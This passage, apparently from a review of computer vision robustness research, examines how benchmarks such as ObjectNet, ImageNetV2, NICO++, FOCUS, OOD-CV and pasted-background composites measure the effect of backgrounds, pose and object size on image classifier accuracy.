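Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's images and tested it on others. On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On all 313 classes, most of which the model had not previously been trained to name, accuracy reached 23%, 28% and 31% with the same numbers of images. They contrast this with an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, in which eight images per class raised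 accuracy by about 37 points on average.

The comparison is uneven because the survey seems to have started with a model that had seen only one image of each new class. Such a model has far more to gain from the next seven images than one already trained on hundreds of images of mugs. The rise from 29% to 45% after 16 images is also fairly large. The experiment with all 313 classes is closer to the survey's conditions, and its low scores do suggest that ObjectNet is unusually hard to adapt to.

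Retraining only the last layer also limits what the experiment can show, because that layer only weights features the rest of the network has already computed. If those features don't distinguish a teapot on its side from other objects, no choice of weights will make it recognisable. The small gains are therefore evidence against a cause that reweighting could fix. They fit an explanation based on rotation and viewpoint, but they fit small objects, dim light, clutter and unfamiliar products equally well, so they don't single out the three controlled factors.

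### What happens when the object is cropped out

Borji tested whether clutter caused part of the accuracy loss by drawing a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the shared classes, then running six models on the contents of the boxes. When several objects of the same class stood together, such as chairs around a table, the box included all of them if possible.

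Borji's crops raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the whole-image scores published in 2019, and by 20 to 30 points over the lower whole-image scores from Borji's own code. The original code was not available, and Borji suspects that Barbu and colleagues had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image, a common way to gain accuracy at test time. The smaller gain is therefore a comparison between scores produced by different image processing. The larger gain comes from consistent processing but is measured from a weak baseline.

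The effect also varied greatly by class. For example, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Borji still agreed that ObjectNet is hard. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, the first version of the reanalysis, Borji (2020) calculated that even adding 30 points to the best published scores would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

Cropping to the same boxes helped much less in an independent test reported in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019). It raised the largest network's accuracy from 36.0% to 41.6% when the network was trained on ImageNet, from 47.0% to 52.8% when trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, and from 58.7% to 63.8% when trained on a still larger private collection. Of the 15 networks tested, 14 gained between 4 and 7 points. The other appears to lose 5.5 points, but its whole-image score is identical to another network's, so the loss is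 probably due to a copying error.

Image size and framing probably explain much of the disagreement. *BiT* shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 512 pixels, then used the central 480-pixel square. ObjectNet's photographs are mostly tall and narrow, with the object near the middle, so this crop had already removed a good part of the surroundings. The larger image size also gave the network more detail. A mug that takes up a quarter of the photograph's width is 128 pixels wide at this size, but only 56 if the photograph is shrunk to a width of 224, a common input size for older models. Cropping tightly to the mug and enlarging the crop to 224 pixels makes the mug four times as wide as it is in the 224-pixel-wide photograph.

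Cropping therefore changes at least three things at once. It enlarges the object, removes neighbouring objects that the model might label instead, and removes most of the room. A model that handled every background perfectly could still gain from cropping because the mug would appear in more detail, so we can't treat the 10-to-30-point gain as the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) zoomed in on the centre of ObjectNet's photographs without using any boxes. As the zoom increased, accuracy rose for all five ImageNet-trained models but fell for CLIP, an early vision-language model. Zooming enlarges the object but also trims the edges of the picture, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of surroundings either. It does show that the benefit of a closer view depends on the model, not only on ObjectNet's photographs.

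Taesiri and colleagues also measured clutter, using an object detector to search for 1,203 kinds of object in photographs from classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. ObjectNet's images contained more objects, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.02 and 0.04 at two detector settings). With thousands of photographs in each dataset, even a slight difference would produce p-values like these. The same test gave p-values below 10⁻²³⁰ for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen to fool ImageNet models.

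The 2019 scores are another reason to doubt that rival objects are the main problem. Barbu and colleagues found that top-5 accuracy, which counts any image where the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell as much as top-1 accuracy. If models mostly recognised the mug but named the table first, the extra guesses should have closed much of the gap. But Borji points out that a crowded scene can contain more than five plausible answers.

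A smaller experiment by Borji helps separate the effect of the background right around an object from that of the rest of the scene. Borji fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-18, separately on three versions of photographs of ten classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with object outlines. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole images, 78.0% on images cropped to the object's box, and 80.3% on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, so a mismatch between training and test images can't explain the differences.

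Replacing boxes with cut-outs removed the background left inside the box, about 42% of its pixels, without changing the object's size. This raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, which could be chance with 300 test images. Cropping whole images to boxes raised accuracy by 11 points, but it both enlarged the object and removed everything outside the box. For these ten classes, the object's size and the surroundings outside the box seem to matter more than the background directly around the object.

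Cropping has the opposite effect on ImageNet, where it reduced strong models' accuracy in tests by Volkov and colleagues, though stricter scoring accounted for part of the loss. Surroundings may help on ImageNet because they correlate with the class, a link that Barbu and colleagues broke in ObjectNet. Alternatively, ObjectNet's objects may be smaller in the frame and so gain more from enlargement. Testing these explanations would require keeping the object's size fixed and changing only its surroundings.

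### Are the photographs simply harder to recognise?

In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people correctly identified the objects in ObjectNet photographs about 95% of the time, which suggests that the drop in accuracy is specific to models. The images people consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of a class or objects seen from angles that hid their shape.

Borji replied that listing the objects in a scene is a different task from naming one object in a box. While drawing boxes, Borji found a shovel hidden by the hand holding it, a printer in dim light, and a pet food container recognizable only by its printed label. Some images were mislabeled, and some classes were hard to tell apart, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such images are.

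*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reported the full version of the ObjectNet team's viewing-time experiment, which measured difficulty more systematically. It used 50 photographs from each of the same 50 classes in ImageNet and ObjectNet, for 2,500 from each dataset. Online workers saw each photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled image then appeared for half a second to interrupt further visual processing, and the worker had unlimited time to choose a class. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers chose the correct class.

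Forty-two people viewed each image, seven at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. The researchers discarded 229 images, mostly for bad labels or crops, which left 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images. They confirmed the early finding that the two datasets are about equally hard for people, and most images in both were easy to recognise. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 of the images, accuracy was close to 100% at 10 seconds.

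The researchers used every ImageNet photograph in each class, but only those ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear. This selection favoured ObjectNet, as did cropping out the clutter, so the full ObjectNet dataset is probably somewhat harder for people than the sample.

Models still did much worse on the ObjectNet crops. After further training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 classes, ResNet-152 scored 90.3% on the ImageNet crops and 64.5% on the ObjectNet ones. This is the best evidence that background is not the main cause of the accuracy lost on ObjectNet, because the gap is still 26 points when the images contain little of the room and few neighbouring objects, and every object fills much of the frame. We can't subtract this gap from the original 40 to 45 points, because choosing among 50 dissimilar classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.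 But most of the 26 points must come from things cropping doesn't remove, which are the object's rotation, the viewpoint, the particular object, and the light and focus of the photograph.

The gap was also larger for images that people took longer to recognise. Among images that people recognised within 17 milliseconds, ResNet-152 scored 93.8% on ImageNet and 85.5% on ObjectNet. Among those that took more than 250 milliseconds, it scored 72.7% and 30.7%. This slowest group includes images that took up to 10 seconds, so its ObjectNet images could be harder than its ImageNet ones even for people. That could account for part of the 42-point gap, but is unlikely to account for all of it, given how well people did in the laboratory. A large CLIP model scored 72.3% and 70.1% on the same slow images, so the difficulty ResNet-152 had with the ObjectNet ones was not common to all models.

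There is little evidence that the images people recognise slowly are the ones with odd poses. Mayo and colleagues checked their ImageNet photographs against existing labels for what was unusual about each image. Annotators had marked pose as unusual in 21% of the images that people recognised fastest and 23% of the slowest. None of the other labels, which included background and lighting, showed a clear trend either. However, ImageNet contains few objects in extreme rotations, so this check provides little evidence about the poses in ObjectNet.

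*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes an experiment on rotation specifically. Twenty-four people saw objects for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by moving coloured noise, and later saw the same pictures with no time limit. They found the untimed task very easy, taking two seconds on average. An oddly rotated object evidently still gives people the information they need to recognise it, so if rotation accounts for much of the accuracy models lose on ObjectNet, the cause lies in the models rather than the photographs.

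## How much control over context can existing photographs give?

ObjectNet's workers could photograph a hairbrush in a kitchen, but they could not place an aeroplane or a deer in a chosen setting. Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) point out in *FOCUS* that searching for existing photographs works for any class, and that even a query like "bird indoors" returns some relevant pictures. However, the settings in these photographs were not assigned at random, so photographs from different settings can also differ in other ways.

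Benchmark builders have used existing photographs in three ways. Some repeat the procedure that produced an older test set, some search for photographs of a class in a particular setting, and some regroup images that already have detailed labels.

### Repeating ImageNet's own procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, that they tried to keep as close to the original as possible. Nobody recorded the context of the images, so ImageNetV2 doesn't reach even the weakest grade of control. It is still useful here because it shows how much accuracy can change when no one intends a shift.

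The researchers searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site also used to build ImageNet, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of ImageNet's original validation images, so old and new images were judged under the same conditions. For each class, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution of the old ones. They then reviewed the images themselves and removed mistakes. The final set had 10,000 images.

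Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original images. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Years of reusing the old test images does not seem to explain the drop. If reuse had tuned models to those images, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one, but each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They did not know why, but suggested object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

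They also drew two easier sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below ImageNet's on the matched set, 3.2 points below on the set where every image had a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above on the set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class. All three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, so changing how strictly the workers' votes were applied moved accuracy by 14 points.

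*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matched set was not truly matched, because ten votes give only a noisy estimate of how clear an image is. The paper compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will land tails half the time from then on.

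ImageNet's original images had already passed one round of selection, whereas the new candidates included many poor pictures. An old image with seven votes out of ten was therefore more likely to be a good picture that had been unlucky, and a new one with seven votes was more likely to be a poor picture that had been lucky. Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of this. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and n workers judge each image, the "matched" set follows the mixture

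n / (n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p_candidates(s).

With ten workers and α = β = 2, values they use for illustration, the first weight is 10/14, so about 71% of the new set resembles ImageNet and 29% resembles the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the ImageNet-like share to 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the first measurement had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new frequencies cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 workers cut it to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 (±1.5) by another. The smallest figure depends on fitted curves, but reweighting alone removes about half the gap, so noisy selection is probably the largest single cause.

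This still doesn't show what the harder photographs look like. Workers may pass over some pictures partly because the setting is odd. If so, some of the accuracy that the correction attributes to selection is also an effect of context.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue instead that more of the new images have several valid labels. Across 315 models, top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When they accepted any valid label, the gap ranged from 0 to 11 points and was under one point for 78 models. The gap was 0 to 6 points on a score that also checks whether the model ranks the other valid labels highly.

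However, the extra labels came from two different projects. One found several valid labels in about 48% of ImageNetV2's images, and the other found them in only 16% of ImageNet's. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite labelled 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels in 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images and 30.0% of the ImageNet images. A model is more likely to be marked right when annotators accept more answers, so generous labelling of ImageNetV2 could have produced much of the narrowing of the accuracy gap.

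Newer models are still less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet's validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 36 models that were either vision-language models or pretrained on very large collections. Their average accuracy was 79% on the validation images and 72% on ImageNetV2. Wrong labels probably don't explain the drop, because Guo counts 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels as wrong, compared with 15.7% of ImageNet's under a similar relabelling procedure.

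We should therefore expect a model to score lower on a collection of photographs of cows on beaches than on ImageNet, even if the beaches make no difference. A better comparison is with photographs of cows on grass collected at the same time and in the same way.

### Searching for an object in a setting

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) contains photographs of 80 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects in chosen settings. Ten settings, such as grass and water, apply to every class. Each class also has ten of its own, which can be actions, colours or accompanying objects. The researchers searched for more than 32,000 phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and downloaded over a million images. Two annotators examined each image, and both accepted about 232,400, fewer than one in four.

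This is selected context, and the shared settings give fairly strong control over it. Most of the settings have at least 200 images per class, so an analyst can give every class the same mixture of settings. With 200 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. With ObjectNet's 40 photographs per class and room, the error would be more than twice as large. However, the settings are broad. "Water" covers swimming, pools and rivers, and if the dogs are mostly in pools and the boats mostly on rivers, the scenery still helps to identify the class.

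Requiring two annotators to agree also affects the difficulty of the test set. Suppose each annotator accepts a clear picture with probability 0.95 and a murky one with probability 0.6. If they judge independently, both will accept about 90% of the clear pictures but only 36% of the murky ones. Unusual settings may well produce more murky pictures, such as a dog half under water, so this check could make those settings look easier than they are. The three versions of ImageNetV2 show that such filtering can change difficulty a great deal.

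Zhang and colleagues propose two measures of the difference between training and test images. Covariate shift is a difference in the pictures themselves. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, and the measure allows for every possible model, covariate shift equals

½ ∫ |p_train(x) − p_test(x)| dx,

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Concept shift is a difference in labelling, measured by how often the labelling rule of one collection disagrees with that of the other. Zhang and colleagues argue from error bounds that a good test set has much covariate shift and little concept shift. The pictures should look different, but "car" should mean the same thing in both. This is a sensible requirement, and tests across older datasets often violated it. But the integral adds up every difference between the pictures, so a high value can't show whether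 the cows are on sand or merely smaller.

Kattakinda and Feizi chose to label more attributes per image rather than cover more classes. Their dataset, FOCUS, has ten classes, including ships, cats, deer and frogs. They searched for each class with one attribute at a time, as in "car in rain", and gathered about 37,000 images. Since a search for rain leaves the place and time of day unknown, Mechanical Turk workers labelled the weather, location and time of day for each image. Around 21,000 images remained after this step. Kattakinda and Feizi treat night, rain, snowfall and fog as uncommon for every class, and a location as uncommon mainly when the search found few examples of it.

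Some combinations of object and setting still have few or no images. FOCUS has 1,606 images of ships on water but five of ships indoors, ten of deer indoors and none of frogs in falling snow. Location therefore still predicts class across the dataset, and the rarest combinations have too few images for a reliable reweighted score.

All the models that Kattakinda and Feizi tested did clearly worse in uncommon settings. They counted any dog breed as "dog", but marked an answer outside the ten classes wrong even if the picture contained that object. Rooms probably contain more of ImageNet's classes than fields do, so part of the drop in accuracy indoors may come from models naming other objects in the picture.

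They also checked whether their uncommon locations were unfamiliar by ImageNet's standards, using a detector set to flag 5% of ImageNet's validation images. It flagged 74.5% of cars on sand, but also 65.2% of cars on streets, where cars usually are. It flagged 26% to 33% of dogs and 86% to 92% of horses, depending on the location. The object's class and the source of the photographs evidently influenced the detector much more than the location did. This is another reason to compare uncommon images with common ones from the same dataset rather than with ImageNet.

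### OOD-CV and the attempt to change one factor at a time

A photograph from one of these searches can be unusual in several ways at once. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to find images that were unusual in only one of five factors: pose, shape, texture, context or weather. The images showed ten classes of rigid objects, such as cars, boats and sofas. An image counted as unusual if it differed from the training images in PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs with 3D pose annotations.

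They ran searches such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then went through the results by hand and kept only images in which exactly one factor was unusual. Annotators drew a box around each object in these images and aligned a 3D model with it to estimate its pose, and at least two other annotators verified the result. Three annotators also went through the reference collection and removed training images that looked too much like the unusual test images. For pose and shape, the researchers could also use the existing annotations to divide the reference images so that the poses and shapes in the test set never appeared in training.

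Five annotators spent more than 650 hours on the work, at about 15 minutes per image, and produced a set of 2,632 new images. This method selects images by context and also filters them on the other factors, so it is stricter than NICO++ or FOCUS. However, while pose is a measured angle, the annotators judged by eye whether an object's texture or surroundings were close enough to those in the training images. They also considered only five factors, so distance and camera quality could still vary.

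Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the reference images. Its accuracy was 85.2% on ordinary test images, and it fell most in unusual weather and least in unusual contexts. They inferred that the model does not rely much on context, but this inference is weak because they had cropped every image to the object's box before classification, which removed most of the context. When an object detector was given whole images, its detection accuracy score fell from 72.6 to 35.6 in unusual contexts, its largest loss for any factor.

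The ranking changed in *OOD-CV-v2*, for which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) added Chinese search terms and a Chinese search engine and expanded the test set to 13,762 unusual images. They again trained ResNet-50 on 8,532 reference images and tested it on crops.

| Unusual factor | Accuracy lost, first version (points) | Accuracy lost, second version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 16.0 | 12.4 |
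| Shape | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Pose | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Texture | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Context | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Occlusion | not tested | 25.4 |

Between versions, context went from the least harmful factor to the most harmful of the five in photographs. Occlusion lowered accuracy even more, but the researchers produced it by pasting animals, plants and people over existing images. Chance can't account for the change in the effect of context. Accuracy on unusual contexts fell by nearly 14 points, while the standard error for each factor in the first version was about two points, based on about 50 images per class and factor.

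The most likely reason is that the new images are more extreme. No common scale compares the strangeness of a background with that of a texture, so a benchmark builder who chooses stranger backgrounds will measure a larger effect from background. The mix of classes may also contribute. In the second version, trains make up 22% of the ordinary test images but 5% of those with unusual contexts. If trains are easy to recognise and the score is a plain average over images, some of the apparent loss from context comes from having fewer trains. OOD-CV therefore gives good evidence that each of the five factors can reduce performance, but very little evidence about which reduces it most.

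It is more informative about combinations. In the first version, unusual context alone lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and unusual pose alone by 11.4, a total of 17.9, but accuracy fell by 24.5 points on images with both. In the second version, the separate losses add up to 26.6 points, but the combined loss was 40.4. Combinations like these could explain some of the accuracy loss on ObjectNet that its separate factors don't.

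### Regrouping images that already have labels

The easiest procedure uses only existing photographs. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) combines COCO's object outlines with COCO-Stuff, which adds outlines of surroundings such as grass, sky and road. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains a cow. A program sorted the pictures, so only the original annotators had checked the labels.

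The program first finds each object's usual context. For an object Y and a possible cue C, it computes

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

the average amount by which the cue covers more of the picture than the object does. If this exceeds 0.05, C counts as context for Y. The rule picks out grass for cows, roads for cars and dining tables for bowls. A picture is a "hard positive" if it contains the object but little of any such cue, and a "hard negative" if it contains plenty of a cue but not the object, like an empty meadow. In the published examples, the dividing line is a tenth of the picture.

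A second definition of hard images uses COCO's captions. A language model converts each image's captions to a vector, and the program compares this vector with the average for training images that contain the object. A cow picture whose captions are unlike those of most cow pictures is a hard positive. Madras and Zemel set the cut-off so that both definitions gave the same number of hard images.

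A standard network did worse on the hard images than on the rest for nearly all 171 objects and surroundings. The finished benchmark, NOOCh, keeps only the 12 tasks where the network's loss rose most, among those with at least 50 hard positives and 50 hard negatives. NOOCh therefore overstates the typical effect. This is a milder form of the problem with ImageNet-A, whose builders kept images that a model had got wrong.

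Madras and Zemel report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random picture containing the object above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the hard images, standard training averaged 0.865 under the first definition and 0.826 under the second. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever combination of object and main context cue the model currently handles worst, raised these averages to 0.911 and 0.849. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water, it raised AUC from 0.691 to 0.929. The method helped most where the context labels used in training matched the definition of context in the test. The second definition was harder on average, but for some objects the first was harder. Neckties, for example, scored 0.742 under the first and 0.822 under the second.

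This is recorded context, and its definitions need checking before the scores. Under the first definition, 1,539 of the 2,585 test images with cars are hard positives, as are 194 of the 445 with cows. That puts about 60% of car images out of context, which is too many for their settings to be rare. The definition can also misclassify close-ups, since a cow that fills 95% of the frame leaves too little room for grass even if it is standing in a meadow.

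The MetaShift test set groups annotated photographs of a class by what else they show. CounterAnimal compares photographs of the same kind of animal on common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. ORIC tests vision-language models with questions about objects that appear in unexpected contexts or are missing from contexts where they would be expected.

The same approach works for factors other than context. Kattakinda and Feizi describe ImageNet-R as a test of unfamiliar renditions, such as paintings of ImageNet's objects, and DeepFashion Remixed as a test of unfamiliar camera viewpoints. DeepFashion Remixed depends on records of how each clothing photograph was taken. A painting of a cow differs from a photograph across the whole picture, so a drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R is no evidence about backgrounds.

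### What else changes when the background changes

Sorting photographs by background doesn't remove the other differences that come with each background, as NOOCh illustrates. One of its hard positives for "airplane" is a picture taken inside a plane. It shows no sky, but it doesn't show the outside of the aircraft either, so a model could fail on it without relying on sky. A hard positive for "car" is a tiny toy on a living-room shelf. A hard positive for "cow" under the caption definition is a picture of a giraffe with several cows in the background, standing on grass.

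An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model recognises 95% of cows that are large in the frame and 70% of small ones, whatever ground they stand on. If 80% of the meadow cows are large, it scores 90% on them. If only 30% of the beach cows are large, it scores 77.5% on those. The 12.5-point gap is due entirely to the cows' size in the frame, though it would look like an effect of the beach.

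Existing photographs show features in combinations that really occur. If cows on beaches usually appear small and against the light, a model intended for beach photographs will face all of these conditions together. The 12.5-point loss is then the right number for judging how often the model will fail, provided the test pictures resemble the ones it will receive. They may not if they come from search results, which over-represent pictures that somebody described. The loss doesn't help someone decide what to fix, because training on more beaches would do nothing for a model whose trouble is small objects.

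The other reply is to match images on whatever has been recorded. In the example, comparing large cows with large cows and small with small would remove the difference. COCO's outlines allow matching by size, and OOD-CV's 3D annotations allow matching by pose. FOCUS has labels for weather and time of day, so an analyst can at least compare sunny daytime pictures with each other.

Matching is only as reliable as the records it uses, which was also an issue in the dispute over ImageNetV2. Suppose annotators label the cows "large" or "small" and are wrong 10% of the time. Cows labelled "large" will then be mislabelled more often on the beach than elsewhere, because more of the beach cows are small. If the analyst matches on these labels and gives the two sizes equal weight, about 5.5 of the 12.5 points remain and still look like an effect of the beach.

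Matching on several factors also leaves few images for each combination. FOCUS has ten classes, two times of day, six kinds of weather and eight locations, which makes 960 combinations even if each picture has only one location. Its 21,000 images would average about 22 per combination, and the uncommon combinations, which are the ones of interest, have far fewer. An analyst also can't match on a factor that no one recorded, such as the breed of the cow or how far away the photographer stood.

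## What do objects pasted onto new backgrounds show, and what does the pasting distort?

Pasting the same cut-out onto several backgrounds avoids unrecorded differences between the objects. However, a model may fail on the resulting image because of the pasting rather than the background.

### How builders make and compare composites

A benchmark builder starts with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Datasets such as COCO already include masks for many photographs. The builder uses the mask to cut out the object, then takes a background from another photograph. If that photograph contains an object of its own, the builder can erase it and have a program fill the hole with plausible scenery, which is called inpainting. Each pixel of the composite is then

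composite = α · object + (1 − α) · background

where α is 1 inside the mask, 0 outside it, and somewhere in between along a softened edge.

A benchmark builder can use the same cut-outs and backgrounds to test a model on the object alone against plain grey, on the background alone, and on the object pasted onto a background from its own class or from a random class. The last two are the fairest to compare because both are composites. If accuracy differs between cows pasted onto other cows' meadows and cows pasted onto streets, the difference should come mainly from the backgrounds. A difference in accuracy between original photographs and composites also includes the effect of pasting.

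Kai Xiao and colleagues applied these conditions to ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-9, introduced in 2020. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) describes a harsher test in the same benchmark, which searches for the background that most hurts a given model on each image. Hard ImageNet (2022) uses 15 ImageNet classes whose surroundings strongly influence classifiers, and compares a model's outputs with and without the object.

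*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) used heat maps to estimate which parts of a picture contributed to a network's answer. For ResNet-50, 68.5% of the total contribution on Hard ImageNet came from outside the object, compared with 31.8% on ImageNet-BG, a set of ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds. These percentages are hard to interpret because a small object leaves more of the picture outside it. Each square of the heat map also draws on a wide area of the image, so a square beside the object can reflect the object.

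Waterbirds, a dataset from 2020, consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In Waterbirds-100, one version of it, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. After fine-tuning on these images, ResNet-50 scored 98.7% on birds in their usual habitat and 41.7% on birds in the other habitat. Setpal and Liu point out that 41.7% is worse than guessing, but a program that used only the background would score 0% on those birds, so the network used the bird to some extent.

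In Waterbirds-100, the training background always predicts the label, so the results don't show how much an ordinary classifier depends on backgrounds. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy, dropping from 82.9% on ImageNet to 74.8% on ImageNet-BG, and the editing may have caused some of that drop.

### Finding one hard set of backgrounds for every model

A benchmark builder also has to decide which background goes behind which object. Choosing backgrounds at random measures average performance, while searching for the worst background gives a stricter test. But if the search is run separately for each model, the models get different test sets and their scores aren't comparable. Li ran the search once, for one group of classifiers, and tested whether the resulting test set was also hard for other classifiers.

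Li took object cut-outs and background crops from COCO photographs, with 100 cut-outs for each of eight object labels (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and 100 crops for each of eight backgrounds (sky, trees, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). At least 90% of each background crop had to show the named material, and no part of the crop could show an annotated object. Li scaled each cut-out so that its longer side was 134 pixels and centred it on a 224-pixel canvas. Li pasted each of the 800 cut-outs once onto each kind of background, which made 6,400 composites.

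Li restricted each classifier's answers to the eight object labels. For each label, Li added up the classifier's probabilities over the ImageNet classes belonging to that label, then took the label with the largest total.

A pairing gives each object label a different background, such as trucks on the sea and cats on grass. There are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves with a similar range of ImageNet accuracy and used the first half to choose the hardest pairing. For each object f and background b, let e(f, b) be the first half's average accuracy on those composites minus its accuracy on the same objects against grey. The hardest pairing π is the one that minimises

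Σ_f e(f, π(f)).

Li then tested the second half, comparing its accuracy on the hardest pairing with its average accuracy on 200 random pairings of the same cut-outs and background crops.

On the photographs used for the search, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. That drop overstates the effect because the search picked the hardest of 40,320 pairings, just as picking the best and worst rooms in ObjectNet exaggerated the gap between them. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only that the drop was at least 1.3 points, below the three-point minimum set in advance.

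Li therefore kept the pairing fixed and repeated the test with 1,600 new photographs. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points. This is good evidence that the pairing lowers accuracy even with classifiers and photographs that weren't used to choose it, at least for ImageNet classifiers and composites made this way.

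Choosing backgrounds image by image worked less well. Li also searched for the hardest background crop for each cut-out, which lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the original photographs. When Li applied the same matches by position to the new photographs, which kept the labels but changed the images, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Most of the original drop therefore depended on the particular images or on luck.

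The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet generally lost the most accuracy. MobileNetV3-Small, which scored 67.6% on ImageNet, lost 8.5 points on the new photographs, while MaxxViT-V2, which scored 86.6%, lost 2.4. The hard pairing didn't clearly reverse the order of any two classifiers that the full set of composites had reliably separated, so it is more useful for measuring how much accuracy each classifier loses than for identifying a different best classifier.

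### Pasting an object back where it came from

Pasting alone can change a model's answer. To check for this, Li pasted each object back into its original position in its own picture and compared the result with the untouched picture. The two pictures differed only in the blending and a slight loss of sharpness from resizing. Li excluded a classifier from the main result if its number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight between the two versions.

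Of the 20 classifiers in the second half, two failed the check on the first photographs and six failed it on the new ones, so the drop from 50.3% to 43.7% is an average over 14. Leaving classifiers out could have biased the result, but the drop for all 20 was nearly the same, at 6.5 points when measured against the average of all 64 combinations.

The check measures only the net change, so many individual changes can cancel out. PoolFormer-S24 classified 26 new photographs correctly only after pasting and nine correctly only before it. It failed the check, but a classifier with 26 changes in each direction would have passed.

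A more serious limitation is that an object pasted back where it came from matches its surroundings too well. Masks often include a thin rim of the old background. A rim of sky around an airplane is invisible when the airplane goes back into the same sky, but forms a bright outline against a brick wall. The original scene also has the right lighting and still contains the object's shadow. The check can therefore detect damage from blending and resizing, but not a mismatch between an object and a new scene.

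Li tested rims separately by trimming one pixel from the edge of every mask, which changed the drop from 6.6 points to 6.8. Blurring the mask edges changed the drop from 6.5 points to 6.2 for all 20 classifiers. Thin rims and sharp outlines are therefore unlikely to explain why the hardest pairing is hard.

### Airplanes on buildings and trucks at sea

Most of the drop comes from two of the eight combinations. For each object, the table compares accuracy on its background in the hardest pairing with accuracy over the random pairings. It also shows how often that background appears in COCO photographs of the object.

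| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Accuracy lost on new photographs (points) | Share of the object's COCO photographs containing that background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train | Trees | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

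Airplanes and trucks account for about 70% of the total. When Li removed both, along with buildings and sea, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on the new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6. The 6.6-point average is therefore a poor estimate of how much an unusual background lowers accuracy for a typical object.

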